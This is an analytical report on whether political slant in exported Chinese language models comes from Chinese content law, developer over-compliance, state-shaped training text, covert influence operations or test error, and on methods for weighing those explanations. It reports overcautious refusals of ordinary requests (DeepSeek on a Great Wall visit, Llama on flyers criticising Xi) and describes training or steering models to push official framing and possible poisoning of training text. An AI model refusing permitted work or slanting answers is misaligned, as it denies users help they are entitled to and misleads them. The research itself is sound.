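# Legally required content controls and covert influence in exported AI models: how to tell them apart

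## What could make an exported model give slanted answers?

Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI make large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and people far outside China use them. On political topics, many of these models decline to answer (a refusal), leave out well-known facts, or present the Chinese government's official account as plain information (state-aligned framing). Researchers have documented this pattern well but know much less about its cause. The cause matters because a domestic censorship law that also affects users abroad calls for a different response than a covert campaign aimed at foreigners.

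Hugging Face (2026), the main site for sharing AI models, reported that Chinese models made up 41% of its downloads over the previous year. Other developers have adapted Alibaba's Qwen models into more than 300,000 derivatives, according to a company statement that Fortune (2026) reported in August.

In April 2026, an analyst at CEIAS, a Slovak think tank on Asian affairs, asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories. The results appear in CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026). When asked how Australia views the current international order, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 gave a four-sentence answer with almost nothing about the Australian government's view. The first sentence is about Australia's active part in that order. The second begins "Under the leadership of the Communist Party of China", and the rest of the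 answer is about China's peaceful development, "a community with a shared future for mankind" (Xi Jinping's signature slogan) and China's willingness to work with Australia.

Moonshot may have trained Kimi to answer that way, a regulator may have demanded it, or the model may merely have picked up the phrasing from Chinese newspapers. The text of the answer is compatible with all three explanations.

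### How a chatbot is built, and what travels abroad

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes the stages of building a chatbot. Developers first collect and clean a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the model processes that text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the strengths of its internal connections) each time the model makes a mistake. The resulting base model has picked up facts, phrasing and opinions from the text, but developers have not yet trained it how to behave with users.

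In post-training, the developer trains the model further on sample answers and rewards outputs that human raters like or that pass some other test. The model learns to be polite, to follow instructions, and to decline certain requests. A developer who wants the model to take a particular line on Taiwan can add examples of it at this stage.

The finished model then goes into a larger system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains several models, such as GPT-5, and much other software. The operator usually places hidden instructions, called a "system prompt", ahead of whatever the user types. Separate filters may check the question or the answer and block either. Changes made at this late stage can also have political effects. xAI, an American company, acknowledged that a change to the response software of its chatbot Grok had steered the chatbot towards a specific political topic.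 *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites this as an example of direct control by a developer.

In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights as a file, so anyone can download it and run the model on their own machines. The file contains whatever pre-training and post-training put into the weights, but not the developer's filters or hidden instructions. Whoever runs the model may add similar ones. The developer cannot recall the file. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that such models often pass through many rounds of modification and redistribution across several jurisdictions, with no central point from which to monitor them.

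Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, found 19 openly released Japanese models that six companies had built on Qwen or DeepSeek. They tested four of the Qwen derivatives with 300 questions from a Chinese test set on national unity, state security and the political system. Two never refused or hedged. The other two did so on 11% and 35.7% of the questions, against an average of 40.7% for the Chinese models in the study. One of them described the Uyghur independence movement as "illegal, violent and destructive". All four had further pre-training on Japanese text, and Ito and Takaguchi could not tell why only two of them retained the Chinese political line.

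### Five explanations

The candidates differ in who acts and on which part of the process. Only one of them has foreign readers as its target.

| Explanation | Who acts | Stage | Aim | Are foreigners the target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandated control | A regulator sets the rule and the developer carries it out | Choice of training text, post-training, filters | To meet the legal conditions for serving the Chinese public | No. The restriction reaches them because the same model goes abroad (spillover) |
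| Over-compliance | The developer | Post-training, filters | To keep a margin of safety against penalties | No |
| Data artifact | Nobody acts on the model; publishers and censors shaped the text beforehand | Data collection, pre-training | None that concerns the model | No |
| Influence operation | A state body, or a company working for it | Any | To shift an audience's views, covertly if it hides the source or purpose | Yes |
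| Error in the test | The researcher, or a hosting company in between | After the model is finished | None | No |

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes mandated control as a system of delegated enforcement, in which the government makes companies responsible for restricting content, audits them, and may fine them or shut them down. Officials don't need to write any of the answers themselves. Under this explanation, Moonshot's engineers trained Kimi to fall back on approved language whenever a question touches on political order, and a question about Australia happened to contain words that triggered it.

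But rules about China's own security and image hardly require a paragraph on the Communist Party in reply to a question about Australia. Over-compliance could explain such an answer. Before launch, a Chinese provider must show that its model handles sensitive questions acceptably and refuses no more than 5% of harmless ones. Companies most likely write the harmless questions themselves, according to CEIAS, so a model can pass and still refuse many questions that only sound political. A developer risks little if its model is too cautious, but may lose its licence if the model is not cautious enough. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek a tourist's question about visiting the Great Wall at Mutianyu, it refused to answer. A regulator is unlikely to have asked for this refusal, which Pan and Xu suspect may be due to a nearby rock inscription praising Mao Zedong.

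Models from companies that Beijing does not regulate can also be overly cautious. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports a test by Meta's Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews the company's content decisions. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick wrote every protest flyer that the testers requested against Donald Trump and King Charles, but none of the five they requested against Xi. It justified one refusal by saying that criticism of leaders could be "sensitive or illegal" in China, although the testers were in Australia.

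A data artifact can arise without anyone making a decision about the model. The Chinese state scripts or curates a great deal of news text, called state-coordinated media regardless of which outlet prints it, and censors remove much of what would contradict it. A model trained on the remaining text will tend to reproduce it. If most Chinese writing about "the international order" uses official phrases, a model is likely to use them too when the subject comes up. Waight and colleagues compare this process to data poisoning, the deliberate planting of text to corrupt a model, but note that the process "does not necessarily require intent".

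Slant by itself is not unusual, either. For *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people. The portrayals differed between models from different regions of the world, and also among the American models. Developers' home regions differ in available text, languages, customers and laws, so a regional difference doesn't by itself show which of these caused it.

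An influence operation requires someone who wanted foreign readers to believe a claim and arranged for the model to output it. Kimi's answer would be clumsy propaganda, since it mentions the Communist Party in its second sentence, but clumsiness alone does not rule out an operation.

Finally, the measurement may be at fault. CEIAS sent its questions through OpenRouter, which forwards them to various hosting companies, some of which may add their own hidden instructions or run altered versions of a model. CEIAS warns that the same question sent by a different path may get a different answer. The analyst also asked each question only once per language and had another AI model, Claude, score the replies. In the Japanese study, Ito and Takaguchi counted stock phrases such as "I cannot answer", but some of their questions ask for help with things that many safety-trained models would decline,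 such as using false information to stir up support for Uyghur independence. Meta's Llama 2 13B scored 21.3% on that count, well above the 11% of one of the two Japanese models that seemed to repeat Beijing's line. The percentages therefore mix refusals caused by political restriction with those caused by ordinary safety training, so the wording of the answers is better evidence.

### Where the explanations run together

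The causes in the table are less distinct in practice. Chinese standards also govern training text and exclude material that the authorities block, including Wikipedia. A model trained under them will lack information about certain events. A regulator required this gap, but from outside it looks like a data artifact, an accidental omission from the training text.

A state could also flood the open web with text in the hope that foreign developers will train on it. The slant would enter through pre-training without any wrongdoing by the developers, but it would still be the result of an influence operation. Calling a slant a data artifact therefore clears the developer but leaves open what the text's publisher intended. Waight and colleagues believe that the influence they measured has so far been indirect and unintentional. In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, written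 for a general audience in Good Authority, they add that they have no evidence that governments have tried to steer models this way, but that they expect such attempts in future.

A state may also like an effect abroad that it did not plan. Suppose officials in Beijing wrote the content rules for Chinese users, later noticed that foreigners were reading the same answers, and were pleased. The foreign effect is then a benefit, which is weaker than a purpose. One way to distinguish the two is to ask what the officials would do if the effect disappeared. If they would leave the rules unchanged, the effect was never their reason for them. If they would rewrite the rules or push exports harder to restore the effect, it has become at least part of the reason. Outsiders can rarely test this directly, but decisions that make sense only with a foreign audience in mind would count as evidence of purpose.

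Separating content, cause, intent and effect clears up much of the confusion. Content is what the answer says, which anyone can read and count. Cause is the step in the model's history that produced the answer, and finding it takes comparisons or experiments on the model. Even a careful comparison may not identify the cause. Pan and Xu found much higher refusal rates in Chinese models but caution that their study does not establish regulation as the cause. Intent belongs to people, so the evidence for it is in orders, contracts and budgets more than in chatbot output.

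Intent doesn't determine how much a slanted answer affects readers. Pan and Xu suggest that politically informed users, who often ask sensitive questions to test the system, learn little new from a bad answer, while people who want basic background may be misinformed without noticing. By that reasoning, Kimi's sudden speech about the Communist Party probably persuades few people, and a fluent answer that omits one fact could have more effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that AI-written text can change beliefs as effectively as human writing in experiments, but it describes real-world use of AI for manipulation as documented and not yet widespread.

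### What "state-linked" covers

Reports on Chinese AI often imply intent by calling a company "state-linked." The term covers at least four kinds of ties: a state may own the company, fund it, license its products, or simply have legal authority over the place where it operates.

DeepSeek's model was giving slanted answers before the company took outside investment, so that investment cannot have caused them. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, controlled nearly all of DeepSeek and for years refused outside money. In May 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the government's China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund was leading the company's first outside investment. DeepSeek closed a round of more than $7 billion in June, according to The Information. When The Next Web published *China's Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round*, before the deal closed, it was still unknown whether the fund's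 stake would carry governance rights. CEIAS got slanted answers to its English questions from DeepSeek's V3.2 model on April 2 and 3, before the first reports of the fundraising in the middle of that month.

The earlier models are subject to Chinese licensing and jurisdiction, but so are all generative AI services offered to the public in China, including those from foreign companies. By November 2025, 611 services had completed the registration that China requires before public launch. Being subject to these rules therefore doesn't show that a particular company is working for the state.

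The same problem arises in news media. *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media via causal inference* separates outlets that a state controls directly, outlets that advance its agenda through ownership or political ties, and independent outlets. It attributes to state media influence about a quarter of the quotations that Radio Echo Moscow, an independent Russian station, picked up from other outlets. An independently owned outlet can therefore carry content shaped by state media, so official-sounding content does not reveal who owns the outlet.

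### Who needs to know the cause

A company that wants to build a product on Qwen mainly needs to know whether it can remove the slant. If the slant comes from a filter on the developer's own service, running the weights elsewhere removes it. If it comes from post-training, more training may help, as it perhaps did for two of the four Japanese models. If the facts were never in the training text, someone has to supply them. The company may also not know to ask about slant. Some of the Japanese derivatives appear as "domestic base models" in projects organised by Japan's economy ministry and its technology agency, a label that Ito and Takaguchi advise treating with caution.

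A regulator needs to know what causes the slant to choose a rule that would work. Restricting models by country of origin makes some sense if Chinese law is the cause, but it does little about a slant that comes from the training text. American models are trained on text from the same web, and Waight and colleagues found that ChatGPT and Claude also give more favourable answers about China's leaders when the question is in Chinese. Requiring developers to disclose their training data would better address a slant from that source.

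A counterintelligence service has the strongest interest in knowing the intent behind slanted answers. Estonia's Foreign Intelligence Service wrote in its 2026 report that DeepSeek conceals key information on matters of Estonian security and inserts Chinese propaganda, and, according to CEIAS, called this a threat. It may well be a threat whatever the cause, since an Estonian official who relies on such an answer is misled either way. But a covert operation is run by people who can be identified and expelled, and who will change their methods once they know they are being watched. A content rule written for Chinese users involves no such people, so a service that mistakes it for an operation will waste its officers' time searching for them, while the opposite mistake would leave a real operation running.

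## What do Chinese rules require, and do they reach users abroad?

If Chinese content rules explain the slant in exported models, they should cover the subjects on which those models refuse to answer or recite official positions. They should also require developers to change the model itself, because a filter on a Chinese website does not affect a copy of the model running on a server abroad. Both points can be checked against the published rules.

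### The 2023 Interim Measures

Seven Chinese government bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, the internet regulator), issued the country's main regulation on chatbots in July 2023. It has 24 articles and took effect on 15 August 2023. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, provides the English text as *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

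Under Article 4, anyone who provides or uses such a service must uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's twelve official values, such as prosperity and friendliness. The article also forbids content that incites subversion or the overthrow of the socialist system, endangers national security and interests, harms the nation's image, incites separatism, or undermines national unity and social stability. The ban also covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and false information.

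Some of these items are very broad. An official could easily hold that an account of the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square harms the nation's image, even though it doesn't incite anyone. Article 4 also requires providers to make their output more accurate and reliable, but it has no guidance for accurate answers that count as harmful.

Article 9 makes the provider responsible as a producer of online content, so a company is responsible for what its chatbot writes, much as a publisher would be. If a provider discovers illegal output, Article 14 requires it to stop and remove the output, report it, and correct the model with further training. The training requirement matters for exported models because further training changes the weights.

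Article 17 also requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator before launch. The phrase is broad enough to cover general chatbots such as DeepSeek's and Baidu's.

Article 21 leaves most penalties to other statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those set no penalty, officials may issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the fault. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, raised the top fine to 10 million yuan, roughly $1.4 million. A large company could pay that without much trouble, so suspension is probably the stronger deterrent.

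Article 2 limits the Measures to the use of generative AI to provide services to the public in mainland China. Companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public are exempt. A Chinese company that served only customers in Brazil or Hong Kong would also fall outside the Measures.

Under Article 20, if a service provided to mainland China from outside breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking. The Measures therefore concern what people in mainland China can read, wherever the service comes from, and contain no duty towards readers elsewhere.

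### The national standard, step by step

An instruction to uphold socialist values is too vague for engineers to build much from. TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, translated the Measures into numerical requirements. It published a technical document, TC260-003, in February 2024 and a draft national standard that May. The final version, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation of the final text by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

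DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so it built the model when TC260-003 was the working text. For most purposes, TC260-003 probably differs little from the final standard. In *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an analyst who writes as Bit Wise found that the standard's May 2024 draft largely repeated TC260-003, and the draft's main thresholds reappear in the final text.

About 40 organisations drafted the standard, including a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, the national computer emergency response team, several universities, and companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud, MiniMax and DeepSeek. DeepSeek's participation shows that the company knew the requirements in detail, but it is weak evidence of anything more, since large firms in most countries help write their industry's standards.

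The "T" in the title marks a recommended standard, which does not bind anyone by itself. But its introduction says it supports filing, testing and evaluation, and Bit Wise expected it might become binding in practice, because companies use it to prepare the documents they submit for a licence. CSET's editors, however, think competition and the pace of new releases may make its stricter provisions hard to enforce.

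Appendix A lists 31 risks in five groups. The eight in the first group repeat the forbidden content of Article 4 almost word for word, including harm to the national image. The second group covers nine kinds of discrimination, the third five commercial violations, and the fourth seven infringements of other people's rights. The last group has two risks, inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information. Most of the list is not about politics, and a compliance officer in Europe would recognise a good part of it. However, the first two groups get more testing than the rest, and the required keyword blocklist has to cover only those two.

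Appendix B sets out how a company should test itself:

| Step | What the company examines | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a data source | A random sample before collection, and another after it | No use of a source if more than 5% of its content is unlawful or "unhealthy" |
| Filtering the training text | At least 4,000 items by hand and 10% of the whole by software | At least 96% clean by hand, 98% by software |
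| Keyword list | At least 10,000 words | Update at least weekly |
| Safety of answers | At least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, once by hand and once by software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | At least 300 from a bank of 500 or more | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | At least 300 from a bank of 500 or more | At most 5% refused |

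The first step screens whole sources, which may be web domains, data suppliers or open datasets. A source's content counts as unlawful or unhealthy if it contains any of the 29 risks in the first four groups. A foreign newspaper that writes mostly about football and interest rates could pass, even if its archive includes some articles about Xinjiang. The company must then filter the collected text and remove those articles one by one. A company that uses foreign text must also combine it "reasonably" with domestic text, but the standard does not define the proportion.

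A model that complies with the filtering thresholds may still have been trained on plenty of material on forbidden subjects, since a 4% allowance in a collection of a billion documents comes to 40 million documents. Companies would also rather restrict a model's output than its training data. Bit Wise quotes an Alibaba article from April 2024 that asks regulators for a more open attitude to training data and suggests heavier restrictions on output in exchange. Bit Wise also cites an anonymous technology worker in Beijing who argues that companies can use non-compliant text and hide it from regulators.

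The next stage is annotation, which supplies the labelled examples for post-training. Functional annotation teaches a model to perform tasks, while safety annotation, which has separate written rules, teaches it how to respond when any of the 31 risks arises. Annotators must be trained in the relevant laws and pass an assessment, and they may not review their own work. A reviewer must approve every safety example, but functional examples need only spot checks.

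One employee at a Chinese AI company may write the model's reply on Taiwan's status, and a colleague then checks it against the company's rulebook before approving it. If legally required controls explain a slanted answer abroad, the slant most likely entered at this stage.

The company must then show that at least 90% of the model's answers are free of the listed risks. A note in clause 5.1 defines model-generated content as the model's original output, before any other processing, so filtering out bad answers afterward doesn't help a company pass. The company has to train the restriction into the weights, and anyone who later downloads those weights gets the restriction too, which makes this note the strongest link between a rule for mainland users and the answers users get abroad.

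A model could fail about half of the political questions and still meet the 90% threshold, if it made no other mistakes. The 2,000-question bank must include at least 50 questions for each of the eight political risks, or 400 in total. If a company includes only that minimum, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 200 political questions, and the model may fail 100 questions overall. If exported models turn out to be much stricter on political subjects than the threshold requires, the written threshold can't be the whole reason. The regulator's own tests and the developers' caution might also contribute.

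### Refuse the extreme questions, answer all the others

Clause 5.2(d) requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously aim to draw out unlawful or unhealthy content. It also requires that "all other questions shall be answered", so it is not a list of subjects that a model must not discuss.

The bank of 500 questions that a model must not refuse covers 13 subjects, with at least 20 questions on each. Nine of the subjects concern China: its system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs. At least 180 of the questions are therefore about China, and many will be political or close to it, so a developer cannot pass by making the model refuse every question about the country.

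If a user asks how China's political system works, the model has to answer because the question is not extreme, but the answer must not harm the national image, endanger the national interest or undermine unity. A careful scholar could probably write a candid paragraph within those limits, but a developer has to produce thousands of acceptable answers cheaply, and the official account is the safest available text. Clause 5.2(b) also favors the official account. It calls for developers to bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception" but does not specify whose perception is mainstream, and most of what circulates inside China about its politics is state-coordinated media.

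The rules thus encourage acceptable answers as well as refusals. They may well produce more acceptable answers than refusals, since most people who ask about China ask nothing extreme. Even a purely domestic rule would produce both, so a fluent pro-Beijing answer is not by itself evidence of an influence operation aimed at foreigners rather than legal compliance.

Other questions do not fit clearly in either bank. "What happened in Beijing on 4 June 1989?" is a neutral question about history, one of the subjects a model must not refuse, but a truthful answer would probably fall under one of the political risks. The developer has to choose between a refusal and an approved account. Under the standard, companies write their own criteria for recognising the 31 risks, so two companies can follow the same text and choose differently.

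The limit on needless refusals is also weaker than it appears. A model may refuse 15 of 300 sampled harmless questions, and a refusal like DeepSeek's on the Great Wall counts toward that limit only if the question bank includes such a question.

### How officials enforce the rules

Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda Partners, explain in *Cybersecurity 2026* that a company makes two filings for a new chatbot, one for the algorithm with the central CAC and one for the generative AI service with the provincial office. Bit Wise lists three documents that a company submits to show it follows the standard: its annotation rules, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. A company can hire an outside agency to run the standard's tests, but according to industry insiders almost every company runs them itself.

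The authorities then get access to the model before release and run their own tests, which may differ from those in the standard. Provincial offices often demand higher scores than the standard does, according to NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services. It advises clients to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions where the standard requires 2,000, and to show a refusal rate of at least 97% where it requires 95%. NetEase has a commercial interest in making the process sound demanding, and its advice dates from the time of the 2024 draft. Still, hidden official tests would explain why a developer might train its model well beyond the published thresholds.

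The number of filed services has grown quickly. China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) counted 346 at the end of March 2025, including DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reported a total of 1,245 by 31 October 2026. Another 955 applications that call an already filed model had completed a simpler local registration. In September and October, 133 services completed the full filing, about two a day. At that pace officials are unlikely to question every model at length, so much probably depends on documents, automated tests and what companies do in anticipation of review.

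Enforcement continues after launch. The CAC runs periodic clean-up campaigns called "Clear and Bright", and in 2025 it aimed one of them at the misuse of AI. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a Chinese law firm's monthly bulletin on AI, reports that in the first phase of a 2026 campaign, officials dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information. It is unclear from these totals how many cases were political. For late 2025, Bird & Bird's *China TMT* lists the regulator's concerns as the impersonation of public figures in sales broadcasts and missing labels on AI-generated content, which have little to do with how a licensed model answers a question about Tibet.

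A mandatory standard on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025. Rules for chatbots that imitate a human personality took effect in July 2026, and DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* notes that they too cover only services offered to the public in China. The same month, China's planning agency said it would speed up work on a general AI law, according to Merits & Tree. That law could change the territorial limits, but the measures adopted since 2023 have mostly kept the limits in Article 2.

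### Does any rule cover weights published for foreign use?

Neither the Interim Measures nor the standard mentions the publication of model weights. Both apply to services, and the standard defines a provider as someone who offers a service through an interactive or programmable interface "etc." A file of weights on Hugging Face is hard to fit into that definition. A company in Shanghai that downloads the file and runs it as a chatbot for the mainland public has to file the service, but the rules do not apply to a company in Nairobi that does the same for Kenyans.

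A regulator could stretch the text to cover openly published weights. People in China can download them too, and an official might call the release itself a service to them. The wording doesn't settle this. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, describes the regulations as unusually well developed for services hosted inside China, above all on political censorship. He adds that released models have some political discipline built into their weights. Webster doubts that Chinese leaders see open weights as a threat to Party rule. A dissident who ran an open-weight model would still have to reach people over platforms with identity checks and surveillance, and the best models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

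Since October 2026 the state has had more direct control over exports. In *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce and the science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. Public comment closed on 15 November. In the meantime, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad or license it for use there, and must state the recipient, destination, purpose and expected value. Technology already in the public domain through open release is exempt.

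According to an account linked to the state broadcaster, the criteria for large models are training compute above 10²⁶ operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capability among the global top ten (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). The draft would also restrict models of any size trained on what Chinese law calls "important data" and ban the export of models trained on "core data". The same account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them overseas.

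The controls place few restrictions on ordinary commerce. A ministry spokesperson told Xinhua that open releases would get near-automatic licences (Xie and Huang, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). A company that lets foreigners use a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface would not need an export licence. The spokesperson said one reason for the controls was to prevent misuse, such as AI-written malicious code.

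As officials and state media have described them, these criteria cover data, size, computing power and dangerous uses, but not what a model says about Taiwan. The controls are some evidence that Beijing pays attention to which models leave the country, at least the largest ones, but not that officials check those models' political answers or want them to have an effect abroad. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says that in July authorities had discussed restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, which would be an odd step for a government that valued them mainly as a means of persuasion.

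DeepSeek has since published its own release policy. The summary, dated 3 December 2026, treats the hosted service and the downloadable weights as separate channels with separate approvals, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that the company will test the model without its website's safety filters before any open release. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Harmful manipulation includes large-scale persuasion and deception, so the policy touches on influence operations, but the four areas do not include the political risks in GB/T 45654.

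In the available texts, no published rule requires a Chinese company to put political restrictions into model weights meant only for foreign users. The restrictions found abroad either carry over from a domestic legal duty or have some other source.

### Why companies may still ship one model everywhere

Cost is the simplest reason for a company to export the restricted model. A company that serves the mainland public needs a model whose raw output passes the tests, so it already has restricted weights. A freer edition for export would need separate post-training and evaluation. The standard also calls for a new safety assessment after each important update, and the two editions would soon diverge. Moonshot or DeepSeek would pay for this mainly to improve answers on subjects that few of its foreign customers, many of them programmers, ever raise.

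An export edition would also be risky for its developer, because anyone could bring a freely downloadable file back into China. If screenshots of a DeepSeek model discussing the Party's crimes circulated in Beijing, the company could point out that Article 2 limits the Measures to services for the mainland public, but it would have to persuade the regulator that decides whether its chatbot stays online. Webster notes that the government can stop companies from releasing weights by legal or other means, and a company that depends on official goodwill has reason to avoid that risk.

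Domestic business customers are another reason to restrict a release. Many Chinese firms build products on open weights and must file those products if they offer them to the public. Starting from a model that already produces acceptable output saves them work.

These are possible reasons, since companies seldom publish their actual ones. But they are strong enough that one would expect the same slanted model at home and abroad even if nobody in China cared what foreigners read. An export version with more slant than the domestic one would be much harder to explain this way.

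### What compliance predicts

If the slant comes from these rules, with some over-compliance on top, audits should find roughly the following.

- Restriction should be heaviest on the subjects in the first group of risks, such as separatism, subversion, national unity and China's image, and light on foreign disputes in which China has no stake. The prediction is softer than it sounds, because "national interest" can stretch to cover almost any question of foreign policy, perhaps even how Australia sees the international order.
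- Models should refuse pointed questions and answer ordinary ones about China's system, history and heroes in approved language. Stock phrases should recur within one company's models, because its annotators work from one rulebook.
- The slant should appear in every language that a service supports, since the question banks must cover them all, English included. English restrictions are therefore no sign of a foreign target. But the standard sets no minimum number of questions per language, so control should be tightest in Chinese and looser elsewhere.
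- Companies should agree on the broad subjects and differ in the details, because each writes its own keywords, test questions and annotation rules. Developers that have never served the mainland public should show less restriction. Identical wording across rival companies would suggest a common script or shared training text.

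## How do intelligence analysts choose between rival explanations?

If an auditor checks those predictions against a Chinese model and all of them come true, the audit has shown only that compliance is a possible explanation, because a covert influence operation could produce the same answers. Intelligence analysts often have to choose between explanations that fit the same facts, and they have methods for doing so, but psychologists who tested the best-known one found little benefit.

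### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is a method from the CIA for choosing between rival explanations. Heuer (1999) describes it in a chapter of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, which republished articles he wrote for the agency's analysts between 1978 and 1986. According to Heuer, most analysts pick the answer that seems most likely, look for evidence that supports it, and stop once they find some. They usually succeed, because most of that evidence also fits the answers they never considered.

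ACH has eight steps:

1. List all the reasonable hypotheses, preferably in a group of people with different views. Heuer thinks more than seven may be unmanageable.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one. The list should include the analyst's own assumptions, and anything that ought to be there but isn't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis, inconsistent with it, or irrelevant.
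4. Reword, add or merge hypotheses where necessary, and delete evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart.
5. Work down each column and try to refute the hypothesis. The one with the least evidence against it is provisionally the most likely.
6. Find the few items that drive the conclusion and ask what would follow if they were wrong.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the losing ones.
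8. Say in advance which future observations would change the conclusion.

The third step matters most. Evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well has no diagnostic value, however much of it there is. A doctor can tell from a fever that a patient is ill, but learns little about which illness it is, because many illnesses cause fever. Kimi's paragraph on the Communist Party has the same limitation, since several rival explanations fit it.

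The fifth step gives more weight to evidence against a theory than to evidence for it, because anyone can list many facts consistent with a favourite theory, while one solid fact that contradicts it may be enough to reject it. Such facts are scarce with AI models. Someone running an influence operation could want a model to say almost anything, so hardly any answer strictly contradicts the hypothesis of covert influence. An analyst therefore needs to know how much better one explanation fits than another, which a plus or minus sign doesn't record well.

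Heuer also suggests merging two hypotheses if no evidence distinguishes them. If officials in Beijing decided to influence foreigners by letting the domestic model be exported unchanged, it would give the same answers as under ordinary compliance, and no test of the model could separate the two explanations. But merging them would hide the difference in intent, so a counterintelligence service would do better to keep both and look for evidence outside the model.

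The matrix is also designed for rival hypotheses, but the law, an anxious developer and the training text may all slant the same model. An analyst can add a column for a combination of causes, or ask a narrower question, such as whether anyone intended an effect abroad.

### Bayes' rule in terms of odds

Heuer allows analysts to replace the plus and minus signs with numbers. For each cell, they estimate how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, uses the same numbers.

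For a hypothesis H and evidence E, the rule is P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E), where the vertical bar means "given". Writing it out for two hypotheses and dividing one line by the other removes P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, which is usually hard to estimate. What remains is the odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the ratio of the two hypotheses' probabilities before the analyst sees the evidence, and the posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

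Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is part of an influence operation and a 90% chance that its slant comes from compliance, ignoring other explanations for simplicity. The prior odds of an operation are then 1 to 9. All the numbers in the table are invented, and each row starts again from 10%.

| Finding | Probability if it is an operation | Probability if it is compliance | Likelihood ratio | New chance of an operation |
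|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses to discuss Tiananmen | 85% | 90% | 0.94 | 9.5% |
| The export version is more slanted than the domestic one | 30% | 2% | 15 | 62.5% |
| A comparison finds no such difference | 70% | 98% | 0.71 | 7.4% |

The refusal is only weak evidence against a covert influence operation, since someone who wanted to persuade foreigners would have some reason to give them an answer.

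Extra slant in the export version is strong evidence of an operation because compliance would rarely produce it. Finding no difference between the versions lowers the chance of an operation only a little, because most operators in this example would not have made a second version.

The weak point is the 10% prior, which is a guess because nobody has counted the exported models that turned out to be influence operations. A colleague who starts at 1% and accepts the same ratio of 15 ends at 13%, while one who starts at 50% ends at 94%. The three analysts agree about the evidence but would give a minister very different advice. Analysts can help by reporting the ratio as well as the conclusion, so that readers can apply it to their own prior.

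### Evidence that is not independent

An analyst can multiply the likelihood ratios of several findings only if the findings are independent under each hypothesis. This means that, assuming the hypothesis is true, one finding must not change the probability of another.

Suppose Party slogans in a model's English answers are three times as likely under an operation as under compliance (another invented number). Five research groups audit the model, and all of them find slogans. Multiplying five 3s together gives 243, which raises the odds of an operation from 1:9 to 27:1, or a 96% chance.

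This is a serious mistake because the five groups tested the same weights with similar questions. Once the first group had found slogans, the other four were almost sure to find them too, whatever the cause. The ratio for the second audit should compare how probable its result is under each hypothesis, given the first result, and that ratio is close to 1. Together, the five audits multiply the odds by little more than 3, which gives a 25% chance.

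Repeated audits help rule out one rival explanation, error in the test. If a second team runs the weights on its own computers and gets the same answers that CEIAS got through OpenRouter, the hosting company is no longer a plausible cause. After that, a sixth audit of the same kind would barely help analysts choose between legal compliance and an influence operation.

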